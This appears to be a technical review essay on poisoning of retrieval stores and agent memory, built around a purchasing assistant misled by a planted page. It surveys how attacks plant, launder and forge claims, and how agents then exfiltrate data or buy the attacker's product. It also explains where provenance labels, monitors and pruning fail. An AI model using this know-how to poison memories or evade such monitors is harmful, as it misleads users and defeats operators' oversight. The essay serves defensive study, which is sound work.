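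The summary does not account for the whole gap, because agents could also see the message they were answering. When the researchers hid that message, the gap fell to 0.097. On a different measure, which averages all the later agents' messages, the summary alone raised toxicity by only 0.012. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 0.015 even when agents saw both the summary and the message. The effect seems real, but its size depends a great deal on the model and the measure. (The paper also puts at least 99% of the summaries below 0.03, which is inconsistent with a mean of 0.085 in the hostile runs.)

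Cleaning the text earlier worked much better. Rewriting finished summaries that scored as toxic left a gap of 0.086, while redacting toxic messages before they reached the transcript or the summary reduced the gap to 0.0004. This comparison slightly overstates the importance of timing, because early redaction also cleaned the message that the next agent read. Wang and colleagues still have a good reason to recommend cleaning text before summarising it, since a classifier can recognise an insult more easily than a polite account of one.

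The study applies to false facts by analogy. Suppose the planted page about vendor B contains hidden text or repeats the buyer's question, which a filter could detect. Once the assistant has rewritten the page as "Vendor B is the approved replacement for plant A", those signs are gone, and a filter that checks only saved memories would find an ordinary sentence about a supplier.

A false fact is easier to follow than a hostile tone in one respect. A summary can pass on hostility without repeating any of the original words, but it has to state the false fact in some form, so a search for "vendor B" should find it. Removing the fact before summarising is harder, because the system would first have to recognise it as false. To attach a source label at that stage, the system only needs to know which page it is about to summarise.

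### What a retrieval log can show

The system needs a record of what the model read to carry labels forward. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, tested how much can be learned from a log of an agent's tool calls. In the attacks tested, the agent's memory contained a malicious rule to send information to an outside address. A monitor checked the log for a memory lookup followed by a send.

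| How the rule reached the model | Successful attacks with a logged lookup before the send |
|---|---|
| The agent requested it through a logged tool call | 289 of 289 |
| Other software added it to the prompt, in an imitation of MINJA | 0 of 141 |
| Other software searched a vector store and added the result | 0 of 53 |

Either all of the attacks had a visible lookup or none did, depending on the system's design. In the systems with none, the agent made no lookup that the log could record. The same is true of ordinary RAG. The purchasing assistant's software puts the web claims into the prompt before the model starts, so a log of the model's own tool calls would not include them.

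Standard monitoring tools can already record the software's own retrievals as separate events, as Leong points out. An operator who wants to prune later should turn on this recording and make sure each event includes the identifiers of the retrieved claims.

Even a complete list of lookups does not show what caused an action. A log can show that an agent looked something up before it sent an email, but not that the lookup returned the malicious rule or that the agent used it. In one group of 40 successful attacks, the agents already had the rule in context, yet 12 of them looked up unrelated, harmless facts before sending. It helps to log the content as well. In a repeat of one experiment, Leong recorded the text that agents saved to memory as well as the act of saving. The monitor flagged 37 successful attacks because the agent saved something before sending, and in all 37 the agent had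 saved the attacker's rule.

Leong has withdrawn several claims from an earlier version of the study, including a recommendation to use the lookup-then-send pattern as a first filter for attacks. The pattern also appeared in 25–58% of harmless sessions, depending on the model. If 1% of sessions were attacks, fewer than 4% of the sessions flagged would be attacks.

Leong also withdrew the result that a trained classifier had caught 90% of attacks on newer models, because the published files contained no data or code that could reproduce it. Leong no longer claims that any of the planned tests showed the true rate of exceptions to be at most 10%, because the 289 attacks came from only 87 distinct scenarios and no single test covered enough of them.

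The last withdrawn claim is Leong's explanation that agents made fewer lookups when the rule was already in their context because they chose not to look it up. The rule was missing from the memory they could search. In a controlled test, agents retrieved the rule from memory in all 108 runs when it was stored there, and in none of the 108 runs when it was not.

The basic finding about logs still holds, since it follows from how the systems work. It should also apply to false facts, because it doesn't depend on what the memory contains.

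### From a wrong answer back to its passages

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGOrigin, which is built for cases where an investigator has a wrong answer but no useful log. It needs the question, the wrong answer and access to the store, but not access to the internal workings of the retriever or the main model.

1. RAGOrigin ranks the stored passages by similarity to the question and divides them into groups of five, the number the retriever normally returns.
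2. The model answers the question from each group in turn. The search stops when half of the groups tested so far have failed to produce the wrong answer. All the passages in the tested groups, typically a few dozen, become suspects.
3. RAGOrigin gives each suspect three scores: its similarity to the question, how well a small language model can predict the question after reading it, and how strongly it leads that model to the wrong answer.
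4. It puts the scores on a common scale, averages them and sorts the suspects into two clusters. It treats the cluster with the higher average as poison.

For a suspect u, a question q and a wrong answer r with m tokens, the score for producing the wrong answer is

G(u) = (1/m) Σ log P(rⱼ | u, q, r₁, …, rⱼ₋₁)

A passage about the closure of plant A would score highly if it made the model much more likely to write "vendor B" in reply to the buyer's question.

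Across nine attacks and five datasets, with five planted passages per question, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the genuine passages under suspicion and missed at most 1% of the planted ones. Removing the flagged passages left no attack with a success rate above 1%. Each investigation took about two seconds on a machine with eight GPUs. Two general tools for attributing answers to passages did much worse on the Natural Questions dataset. ContextCite classified 64–76% of the suspect passages correctly, and AttriBoT 53–69%.

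RAGOrigin also did badly when it examined only the five retrieved passages, missing 48% of the passages planted by *PoisonedRAG*'s standard attack and 80% of those planted by an attack called Phantom. Zhang and colleagues argue for a wider search because planted passages ranked just below the cut-off could cause the same error again after a clean-up. Their figures suggest a second reason to search more widely. In both tests, the accuracy and the miss rate add up to exactly 100%, as they would if nearly all the retrieved passages were planted. A method that always makes two clusters would then have to label some planted passages as clean.

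For the same reason, RAGOrigin would label passages as poisoned even in a clean store, so the investigator first has to establish that an attack took place. The researchers suggest asking the model the same question without any passages. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error probably comes from the model itself. This test correctly identified 97% of errors that occurred without an attack.

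False reports are a more serious danger. An attacker could report a correct answer as wrong, and RAGOrigin would trace the answer to the genuine documents behind it. If the operator deleted those documents automatically, the attacker would have removed good evidence without gaining access to the store. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person check each report.

Claims that work in combination are another difficulty. The researchers tested pairs of planted passages that misled the model only when it read both, and RAGOrigin classified at least 96% of the suspects correctly. But each passage began with the target question, and that similarity may have made them easier to detect. In the purchasing example, the false closure report works together with the partner's genuine document, so a method that scores passages one at a time might flag that document too.

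Another limit is that RAGOrigin traces an answer only to text in the store. If the assistant answers from its own saved summary, d3, RAGOrigin may correctly identify d3 as the cause but not the web page. The investigator still needs a record, made when the assistant wrote d3, of what the assistant had read.

### Tracing influence inside the model

Other methods measure influence inside the model while it processes the passages. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, present TRACE, which runs before the model answers and does not need a report of an error. It calculates how sensitive the model is to each token in a retrieved document:

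I(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ)‖

Here y is the phrase "Yes, the answer is:", and the gradient ∇ measures how much a small change in the vector for token xᵢ would change the probability of that phrase. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens from each document, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins adjacent tokens into phrases and looks for phrases that appear in several documents.

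TRACE then repeats the calculation with each recurring phrase in place of y. If the same influential words still appear in several documents, TRACE raises an alarm. For the purchasing assistant, it might find that "vendor B" has an unusually strong influence in four of the five retrieved pages.

The tests used *PoisonedRAG*'s attack on six open models. In its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected over 90% of attacks for nearly every model and dataset. A stricter setting kept false alarms below 10% overall, but no single setting achieved both. In a test of three models, an intermediate setting detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. At those rates, if 1% of questions retrieved poisoned documents, about one alarm in sixteen would be real. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE for initial screening, with further checks on anything it flags.

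TRACE looks for repetition, so it cannot handle the purchasing attack as originally described, with one planted page. It can also mistake agreement among clean documents for an attack. When the researchers assembled 17 sets of clean documents, each with at least three that supported the correct answer, the false alarm rate rose to 39%. TRACE also needs the model's gradients, so a company that can use its model only through an outside API cannot run it.

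An alarm applies to the whole set of retrieved documents and does not identify the poisoned ones. However, TRACE often reveals the attacker's answer, about 90% of the time on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO and over 70% on HotpotQA. An operator who learned that the suspicious phrase was "vendor B" could search the store for it. Some of the results might be genuine mentions of the company, so the operator would need to check them before deleting any.

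### Testing by removal

The most direct way to find out whether a passage influenced an answer is to remove it and run the question again. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, apply this to an agent's memory after someone has noticed harmful behaviour. For each memory m that the agent retrieved, they calculate

influence(m) = h(original answer) − h(answer without m)

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If removing m makes the harm disappear, its influence is 1. An event that involved ten memories takes ten reruns.

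MemAudit combines this with a contradiction score, which is higher for memories that conflict with others on similar subjects, and deletes the memories with the highest combined scores. Tan and colleagues tested it against MINJA, the attack that plants memories through ordinary-looking queries. In the question-answering task, 20% of memories were poisoned. In the other, 15% of a shopping agent's memories were poisoned, and the agent bought the attacker's chosen product when a user asked for a toothbrush.

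| Task and model | Attack success before | Removal test only | Contradictions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70% | 32% | 46% | 0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 34% | 32% | 0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70% | 28% | 49% | 10% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83% | 48% | 47% | 0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 46% | 45% | 0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80% | 46% | 50% | 0% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 0% instead of 10% for DeepSeek on questions.)

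The combined results are impressive, but they depend on giving the removal test 60% of the weight. With 40% or 80%, attacks still succeeded 19–40% of the time. MemAudit also stopped working when the share of poisoned memories rose only slightly. With 25% of memories poisoned, attacks on the question task succeeded 40–70% of the time after the clean-up. With 24% poisoned, attacks on the shopping agent succeeded at least as often as before. Tan and colleagues suggest that restoring an earlier state may be more appropriate at that point.

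Harm was also unusually easy to identify. In the question task, the attack replaced correct answers with the labels E to H, and MemAudit counted any of those labels as harmful when the question contained the attacker's trigger word. By contrast, an operator investigating a false claim about a supplier would first have to find out that it was false.

Removing one memory at a time fails when another can take its place. A larger number of poisoned memories makes this more likely, which probably explains much of MemAudit's sudden decline. Genuine evidence causes the same problem. The conclusion that part K cannot be ordered (d1) follows either from the stock reply (a1) or from the web and partner claims together (w1 and p1):

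| Claims removed | Does d1 still follow? |
|---|---|
| w1 | Yes, from a1 |
| p1 | Yes, from a1 |
| a1 | Yes, from w1 and p1 |
| w1 and a1 | No |
| p1 and a1 | No |

Removing one claim at a time would wrongly suggest that none of the three matters. Removing each combination in turn would give the right answer, but ten passages have 1,023 combinations, and each might need several runs because a model's answers vary.

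Source labels make this much more manageable because the operator can remove a whole feed at once, and three feeds have only seven combinations. The assistant needs only one of these tests to decide whether to keep d1 after the web feed is withdrawn. It repeats the question without any web claims and checks whether it reaches the same conclusion.

### Three ways to record influence

A store can record everything the model retrieved, only what the model cites, or only the material that a removal test shows to matter. Each choice leads to different mistakes when the operator prunes.

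**Recording everything retrieved** is cheap and rarely misses a source, but it includes many that had no effect. Suppose a bad source supplied 5% of the passages in a store, and each saved conclusion drew on ten passages chosen independently. The share of conclusions with at least one bad passage in their record would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A summary of five such conclusions would have a 92% chance of including one. Pruning by this record alone could remove most of an assistant's higher-level memories because of one fairly minor source. Real retrieval is less random, so the damage would probably be concentrated in the topics the source covered.

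**Recording citations** gives a much shorter list. *Remembering Through Change* (Tang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes MHG-Mem, a memory system for agents that handle text and images. When the model summarises how something has changed, such as the price of a backpack a user is considering, it has to name the stored fact behind each value. Each fact links back to the original conversation or image. If one price came from a bad page, an operator could find that value without distrusting the rest of the history.

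MHG-Mem rejects a summary if it cites facts that are not in the relevant group. This catches invented references, but not sources that the model used without citing. For example, a planted page might lead the assistant to disregard plant A's own website, and the assistant might then cite only the partner's document. The conclusion would remain if the web were withdrawn as a source, even though it depended on the planted page.

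**Testing by removal** measures influence directly, but it takes extra model calls and can overlook evidence that has a substitute. These are plausible records for d1 under each method:

| Method | Recorded support for d1 | Effect of withdrawing the web |
|---|---|---|
| Everything retrieved | w1, w2, p1 and a1 together | Removes d1, although the stock reply still supports it |
| Citations | p1 | Keeps d1, but credits the partner with supporting it alone |
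| Removing one claim at a time | None | Keeps d1, with no record of when to withdraw it |

The recommendation of vendor B is simpler because it depends only on the web claims. All three methods would probably remove it correctly if the model cited at least one of those claims.

The methods work better together. The retrieval log can identify every conclusion that might depend on the bad source, and the assistant can then rerun only the steps that produced them, leaving out that source's claims. In a store of 10,000 conclusions, the 40% figure above would mean about 4,000 reruns, which is a lot of work but much less than rebuilding everything. Citations could help the operator decide which conclusions to check first.

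This requires the system to have logged its retrievals from the start and kept the other passages that the model read. The system also has to rerun the steps in order, because an assistant that draws on an old summary while checking a newer one could bring the false claim back. If a saved memory mixes poisoned content with a true fact, the assistant has to rewrite it from the remaining sources. If the system never recorded what the model read, the operator can search for wording related to the attack, but has no reliable way to tell which other memories the attack influenced.

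## How far can a source label be trusted?

Even if a system keeps every source label when it rewrites a claim, the label only identifies who made the claim. It does not show that the claim is true. An operator who relies on labels has to allow for three different problems:

| Problem | Example from the purchasing assistant | Would a signature reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The label is forged | An attacker uploads a false document under the partner company's name | Yes |
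| The label is genuine, but the source is compromised | An intruder with a partner employee's password changes who makes part K | No |
| The source is honest but wrong | The partner's document is two years old, and a second plant now makes part K | No |

The damage these problems do depends on how the system uses its labels. It can rank claims by trust, limit what it does in response to an untrusted claim, or withdraw a source's claims after someone finds a problem. Most experiments have tested ranking.

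### What a signature proves

To sign a document, a publisher computes its hash, which changes if anyone alters the text, and processes the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this text. It does not prove that the signer obtained the key legitimately, that the text was true when signed, or that it is still true.

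The first version of RAGShield, from April 2026, applied this idea to RAG. Patil treated documents like parts in a supply chain, each of which needed an attestation, a signed statement of its origin, before the store would admit it. RAGShield also ranked documents from more trusted sources higher. To catch insiders with valid keys, it compared each new document with those already in the store. (The version described earlier, which checks amounts in tax documents, came later.)

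Patil tested the design with simulated signatures on a store of 500 passages and 200 questions from Natural Questions. These are the attack success rates:

| Attacker | No defence | Signatures only | Contradiction checks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider using the Phantom attack | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Forger | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid key | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
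| Insider who also plants supporting documents | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% |

Signatures stopped everyone without a valid key and nobody with one.

The contradiction checks stopped all five attackers without signatures, so the test does not show that signatures add anything. Patil's own version of RobustRAG, the voting defence, did almost as well, with attack success of at most 0.5%. The paper's conclusion that RAGShield outperformed RobustRAG against insiders does not match its results, which give 0% for both. The attacks were weak even without a defence, so a harder test might show a difference between these methods.

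The contradiction checks examined new documents and treated existing ones as the baseline, so an insider could get past them by editing a document already in the store. Patil changed a single number in each of 20 documents, for example 1788 to 1789, and the attack succeeded 17.5% of the time. The checks also need a mostly clean store. Attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time when 5% of the store was already poisoned, and 12.9% of the time when 10% was.

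Patil recommends recording each document's hash when it enters the store and requiring a new attestation for every change. An insider could sign that attestation too, so a second person should probably have to approve changes to important documents.

Signing also requires publishers to cooperate. Patil notes that most US government documents have no signing infrastructure, although the Government Publishing Office already signs the Federal Register. The purchasing assistant's partner could sign its documents, and the stock API could sign its replies. Signatures help much less on the open web, because the attacker who wrote the page about plant A could add a valid signature with their own key.

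### Labels for text the assistant writes

A publisher's signature covers only the text the publisher signed, so the system has to supply its own label when the assistant summarises a document. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, proposes a rule for this called origin-bound authority. A monitor labels each memory when the system saves it, based on the channel the text arrived through, regardless of its content. A web page presented as official company policy is therefore still labelled as a web page.

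The label determines how the agent may use the memory:

| Origin | Permitted use |
|---|---|
| User or trusted tool | Can justify actions such as payments |
| Agent's own notes | Can inform answers |
| Untrusted outside content | Cannot justify an action, though the agent may mention it along with its source |

A summary gets the lowest trust level among its sources, and a tool's output gets the lowest trust level among its inputs. The assistant's saved summary, d3, would be untrusted because it draws on the planted page, even though it also draws on the partner's document and the stock reply.

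Louck's rule is meant to stop three kinds of laundering. The agent may rewrite a planted claim in its own words, a trusted tool may repeat the claim, or several planted items may appear to confirm one another. If D(x) is the authority of memory x, and τ is any combination of these changes, the rule requires

D(τ(x)) ≤ D(x)

so none of them can make a claim more authoritative. Louck calls a scheme with this property "non-malleable".

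Untrusted labels spread, especially if the system counts everything in the prompt as a source, so an agent that reads the web all day could end up with few notes it is allowed to act on. Louck accepts wrongly applied untrusted labels as the safe kind of error. This is reasonable for payments, but it would make the labels less useful for deciding which conclusions to keep after an attack.

The rule also depends on authenticated channels. If an intruder takes over the stock API, everything the API returns will have a trusted label, and so will any summary based only on its replies.

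### Ranking memories by trust

Labels can be correct and still fail to protect answers. *Utility Under Attack* tested this with 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark whose answers are hidden in long chat histories. For each question, a language model wrote three short exchanges that stated the same false answer. In one case, the user had 20 Spotify playlists and the planted exchanges gave the number as 15.

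The 360 planted memories made up about 1.2% of the store. They contained no instructions, and the memory system's content filter accepted all of them. Each was labelled untrusted, while the genuine memories were labelled internal.

The system ranked memories by a weighted sum:

score = wₛ · similarity + wₜ · trust + other terms

Trust was 0 for untrusted memories and 0.7 for internal ones. The study compared the system's shipped weights with "corrected" weights that gave trust more importance.

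| Test | Accuracy | Poisoned share of retrieved memories | Questions with a planted memory ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack, trust ranking off | 30.0% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Attack, shipped weights (wₛ = 0.60, wₜ = 0.15) | 31.7% | 20.0% | 87% |
| Attack, corrected weights (wₛ = 0.45, wₜ = 0.35) | 47.5% | 8.8% | 2% |

The system retrieved 15 memories per question, so a 20% share means that all three planted memories reached the model on average. The shipped weights made no significant difference. The corrected weights kept out more than half of the poison but recovered less than a third of the lost accuracy.

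Simple arithmetic explains the difference between the two settings. If the other terms are equal, an internal memory outranks an untrusted one only when the untrusted memory's advantage in similarity is less than

0.7 · wₜ / wₛ

This margin is 0.175 with the shipped weights and 0.544 with the corrected ones. The planted memories were worded like the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32 over the genuine evidence, enough to overcome the first margin but not the second.

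In the main test, only the poison was labelled untrusted, which made the labels look more informative than they usually are. The study therefore ran two more tests. The first labelled 18.7% of the store, all of it harmless, as untrusted before adding the poison. The second used no poison but labelled the memories with the correct answers as untrusted.

| Untrusted material | Accuracy, trust ranking off | Accuracy, corrected weights |
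|---|---|---|
| Poison and harmless memories | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| The correct answers | 85.8% | 4.2% |

The 70% figure makes the system look better than it is. None of the harmless untrusted memories contained an answer, so ranking them lower removed distractions as well as poison. In the other test, the system retrieved no memory containing the answer for any of the 120 questions. It usually responded that it did not know, which is better than a false answer but still makes the memory useless.

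The same memory system treats replies from outside tools as untrusted, so with the corrected weights, older internal notes about part K could push the current stock reply out of the purchasing assistant's results. An attacker could also exploit the ranking by getting a genuine source labelled as untrusted.

*Utility Under Attack* concludes that no weight in this kind of sum can both resist an attacker and keep useful untrusted content. The evidence is suggestive, since the study measured only two settings. The paper also overstates how completely the corrected weights exclude untrusted memories. Its calculation shows that an untrusted memory cannot outrank an internal one with a similarity above about 0.5, but the untrusted memory stays out of the results only if 15 others outrank it. This probably explains why some poison still got through in the main test.

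The study suggests limiting the share of results that untrusted memories can occupy, but does not test this. A limit would prevent useful untrusted content from disappearing, but would do less to stop poisoning. A limit of two places in 15 would still have admitted two of the three planted memories for each question, and several of the attacks described earlier often succeeded with just one document.

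### Why one kind of attack fell so sharply

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested source labels against a wider range of attacks. Their benchmark contains 1,227 cases at three levels:

- **Level 1:** one memory is directly harmful, such as a false claim that a company's software service has moved to the attacker's address.
- **Level 2:** several memories are harmful only together. One might mention a second service, another might describe it as faster, and a third might give the attacker's address for it.
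- **Level 3:** a memory has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as an instruction to copy an outsider on the end-of-month financial report.

The main measure, the behavioural corruption rate, is the share of later tasks on which the agent's reply matches what the attacker wanted. The researchers tested ten models with three kinds of memory store.

The source-reliability defence multiplies each memory's relevance score by a weight for its source, then gives the model the three memories with the highest scores. Background records get a weight of 1.0, summaries 0.9, user messages 0.7, tool results 0.4 and messages from other agents 0.3. A tool result therefore has to be more than 2.5 times as relevant as a background record to outrank it.

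These corruption rates give equal weight to each family of similar cases:

| Defence | Overall | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 51% | 52% | 79% |
| Source reliability | 57% | 50% | 13% | 76% |
| Memory sanitisation | 26% | 10% | 32% | 34% |
| Combined defence | 9% | 3% | 10% | 13% |

(Counting every case equally gives similar results: 63% overall without a defence, 52% with source reliability and 27% with sanitisation.)

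The model sees only three memories, which helps explain the large drop at level 2. A level 2 attack works only if all its pieces reach the model together, so pushing one piece down to fourth place defeats it. At the other levels, the attacker needs only one of the three places. The defence would probably help less in a system that retrieves ten or twenty memories. Gao and colleagues found that undefended level 2 attacks became much more successful as they increased the number retrieved.

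The weights also did little against planted user messages, which made up 481 of the 1,227 cases. A weight of 0.7 is a small penalty, and correctly labeling the user as the source does not show whether the message is malicious.

When there was no attack, using source reliability lowered accuracy only from 90.3% to 89.9%. But those tests used only background records, most of which had full weight, so they could not have revealed the loss that *Utility Under Attack* found when the correct answer came from an untrusted source.

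Memory sanitisation strips instruction-like wording from the text, estimates whether the rest would overwrite something already in memory, and rejects memories that seem too risky. It did much better than source weights here, but the content filter in *Utility Under Attack* accepted every planted memory. The two tests used different poison as well as different filters. Only 277 of the *MemPoison* cases attack plain facts, and the rest target preferences, instructions and the state of a task. Sanitisation may therefore be less effective against a simple false statement about a supplier.

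The combined defence uses the source weights along with two filters that check memories before saving them. One filter, which looks for conflicts with existing memories, reduced corruption to 18% by itself. The full combination reduced it to 9%, so source weights may be useful as one part of a defence. It is unclear how much the weights contributed, because the researchers did not test the two filters together without them.

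### Restricting what an untrusted claim can do

Ranking can leave a false claim in the results when no better-matching trusted claim is available to displace it. Louck's method controls what happens after the model has read the claim. Before an agent makes a payment, changes a setting or sends data, the monitor identifies the important value, such as the payee, and follows these steps:

1. If no untrusted memory suggested the value, it allows the action.
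2. If at least two independent trusted parties confirm the value, it allows the action.
3. If the user has just authorised this exact action, it allows the action once.
4. Otherwise, it refuses.

If the purchasing assistant tried to order from vendor B because of the planted page, the monitor would stop the order unless, for example, both the company's supplier register and its finance system listed vendor B. Adding ten more web pages would not change this. The user's authorisation covers a particular payee and amount, so an attacker cannot change either after the user approves the payment.

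Louck tested this on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers. "Direct" attacks left the planted memory unchanged, while "laundered" attacks disguised its origin in one of the three ways described above.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Trust score based on content | 0% | 68% |
| Links showing what each memory came from | 0% | 47% |
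| Origin-bound authority | 0% | 0% |

Origin-bound authority also allowed every legitimate action that trusted parties had confirmed. Legitimate actions based on unconfirmed outside information needed the user's approval.

The zeros are less surprising than they look, because the rule forbids exactly the actions that the experiment counts as successful attacks, and the experiment gives every memory the correct label. Louck's formal proof also assumes correct labels. It shows that no sequence of steps in a small model of the system lets an untrusted memory authorise an action. The experiments are more informative about whether the rule works with real software. One used Mem0, a memory product that rewrites what it stores. Attacks succeeded in 50% of runs without the defence and in none with it, because the monitor kept its labels in a separate record that Mem0 could not rewrite.

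The 47% result should concern anyone whose store will prune by following links between claims. In that defence, a language model inferred the links, and the store trusted any memory whose source the model could not identify. In a smaller test with three models, Louck distrusted such memories instead. The success rate of attacks that used the agent's own summaries fell from 78% to 0%, but attacks that used a trusted tool to repeat the claim still succeeded 74% of the time. The stricter setting also blocked every legitimate action whose source was unclear.

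Louck argues that requiring two trusted parties limits the damage if one trusted channel is compromised. The published steps only partly support this, because they require a second opinion only when an untrusted memory suggested the value. If an intruder controls the company's supplier register and enters a false payee, the value has a trusted label and the monitor allows the payment at step 1. Requiring two parties for large payments, whatever the label, would be safer.

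The rule does not cover ordinary answers, and Louck acknowledges that planted memories still biased them. The assistant could still recommend vendor B, and a buyer who believed the recommendation could authorise the order at step 3. Showing where the recommendation came from protects the buyer only if they notice the problem.

### Withdrawing claims later

Withdrawal requires less of a label than ranking does. The operator only has to be able to find everything that came from the web crawl, and does not have to decide in advance how far to trust it. Withdrawal is possible even if the operator fully trusted a source until someone discovered an intruder. The poor results for ranking are therefore weak evidence about whether labels are good enough for withdrawal.

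In one *MemPoison* experiment, Gao and colleagues deleted the planted memories from the store, then repeated the search and the task. Depending on the level, 90–96% of the replies that had followed the attacker became correct. But the researchers already knew which memories to delete, while an operator would have to find them by their labels.

Forgery is as harmful to withdrawal by source as it is to ranking. If an attacker files a false document under the partner's name, the document will remain after the operator withdraws the web feed. If the operator then withdraws the partner's claims because of that document, the genuine claims will be removed too. An attacker might forge a document to discredit a good source in this way.

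The store also has to act on the operator's decision. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five memory systems an old policy and the one that replaced it. In one scenario, the new policy no longer allowed a software release after a single review. None of the systems enforced the change in every case. Three of them (cognee, langmem and mem0) never marked the old policy as revoked when the new one arrived as ordinary text. Zep sometimes marked it but did not pass the mark to the application.

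Graphiti returned revoked policies by default, and mem0 did so when the researchers changed one setting. Both ranked the old policy above the new one in every scenario. Agents using these two systems took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling the model to ignore outdated facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%, because the retrieved text did not show which policy was outdated. When the researchers filtered out revoked records before they reached the model, the agents took no unsafe actions.

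The old policies were genuine records from an honest source, so they would have passed any check of their signature or origin. Shen and colleagues argue that a store must also check whether a record is still valid each time the record is retrieved. For systems without usable marks, they built a guard that looks for conflicting facts and withholds the older one. It stopped many unsafe actions but sometimes withheld current facts, including 8 of 25 in one configuration of mem0.

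After quarantining the web feed, an operator should therefore ask the assistant a few ordinary questions about plant A and check which claims the store returns.

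## Selective pruning compared with starting again

Pruning depends on accurate source labels, a record of what each conclusion was based on, and a store that updates its contents when a source is withdrawn. An operator who lacks any of these can instead discard the contaminated store and start again, though most of its contents may be sound.

### What starting again requires

There are three main ways to start again:

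| Method | What the operator does | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | Empties the store and imports the trusted feeds again | The original documents |
| Restore | Returns the store to a saved copy from before the attack | A clean copy |
| Replay | Restores a clean copy, then reruns all later work without the bad source | A clean copy and a log of every later input |

Starting again does not require a record of which claims led to which conclusions, and it removes contamination that nobody has found. Suppose the page about plant A influenced 100 of the memories the assistant wrote, and the operator can trace only 90 of them. A reset would also remove the ten that pruning would miss.

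Singh and Singhal (2026) point out that after an operator patches the vulnerable component, changes the credentials and restarts the agent, the agent will still retrieve the poisoned memory and act on it again.

Tools for restoring a saved copy already exist. One of them, Agent Memory Guard, can take snapshots of a store, according to the newsletter innerloopai. The hard part is choosing a snapshot from before the attack. If the crawler imported the false page on 3 March but no buyer received bad advice until 20 May, a copy from 1 May would seem safe but still contain the page.

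Starting again also requires some provenance, because an operator who does not know which source to leave out will import the same false page into the new store.

The damage a reset does depends on what the store holds. The purchasing assistant can fetch the partner's documents and the stock figures again in an afternoon, but a buyer's corrections and preferences, or the reasons for past decisions, may exist only in the assistant's memory. A reset is therefore much easier to justify for a document index than for the memory of an agent that has worked with the same people for a year.

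### What a small agent kept

In *Selective Revocation and Replay*, Uyar compared selective pruning with starting again on an agent that searches and reads local files. In one example, the agent read a malicious file that told it to consult a restricted document for questions about travel expenses. It saved that instruction as a note, along with a genuine fact about reimbursement. Later sessions tested whether the agent still opened the restricted document and could still answer a question that needed the genuine fact.

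The recovery software started with the identity of the malicious file. Selective replay withdrew everything in memory derived from that file, then reran only the affected steps that write to memory, using clean inputs. Rollback restored an earlier checkpoint and reran everything after it. Uyar tested two kinds of memory, one with separate entries and one with a single running summary.

| Recovery method | Attack still works | Later questions answered correctly | Model calls, separate entries | Model calls, running summary |
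|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Full reset | 0% | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Withdrawal without replay | 0% | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Rollback | 0% | 75% | 17 | 17 |
| Selective replay | 0% | 75% | 9 | 17 |

Removing the contaminated entries without rebuilding anything did no better on the later questions than a full reset. The benefit came from rerunning the steps that had saved good and bad information together.

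Runs with no recovery also made eight model calls, presumably for the later tasks, so the repair itself seems to have taken about one call with selective replay and nine with rollback. Selective replay had no advantage with a running summary, because the software could not safely repair part of the summary and used rollback every time. The purchasing assistant's saved summary (d3) mixes two conclusions and could cause the same problem.

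The main test replaced the language model with fixed rules so that others could reproduce it exactly. Uyar then ran two of the tasks three times each with Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model. The attack persisted in all six runs without recovery and in none of the six with selective replay, which also preserved the genuine facts. These live runs did not include a reset or a rollback, so the comparison with those methods comes only from the simulated agent.

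### A benchmark that scores a reset at zero

PurgeBench (2026), a benchmark that Munirathinam built alongside the memorywire format, tests how well a procedure cleans up a poisoned memory store. It plants 30 entries in five classes, called direct, laundered, dormant, procedural and entangled. The score is

score = [2EU / (E + U)] × R

where E measures how much of the poison the procedure eradicates, U how much useful content it retains, and R how well the store resists the poison's return. The part in brackets is the harmonic mean of E and U, which is low if either one is low.

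Suppose a procedure removes 24 of the 30 planted entries, keeps 60% of the useful content and scores 0.9 for resistance. Then E is 0.8, U is 0.6, and the score is

[2 × 0.8 × 0.6 / (0.8 + 0.6)] × 0.9 ≈ 0.62

Doing nothing scores zero because E is zero, and wiping the store scores zero because U is zero. The score for wiping follows from the formula and is not evidence against resets, since the benchmark does not count good material that an operator imports again afterwards. An operator who wiped the store and then recovered 80% of the useful content from clean sources, with no poison returning, would score 0.89 under the same formula.

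The best of the seven procedures that Munirathinam tested removed every memory from an untrusted source. It scored 0.64 and eradicated four of the five classes, including the laundered entries, which evidently still had usable source labels. If the classes were the same size, E was 0.8, and the score would have been 0.89 with no other losses. The lower score of 0.64 therefore suggests that the purge also removed some useful memories or allowed some poison to return.

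A procedure based on Agent Memory Guard's content detectors scored only 0.036. Those detectors look for signs of injected instructions and leaked secrets, and plausible false statements contain few such signs. This result supports withdrawing entries by source rather than screening them again, although Munirathinam created both the benchmark and the recovery tool, and the test had only 30 entries.

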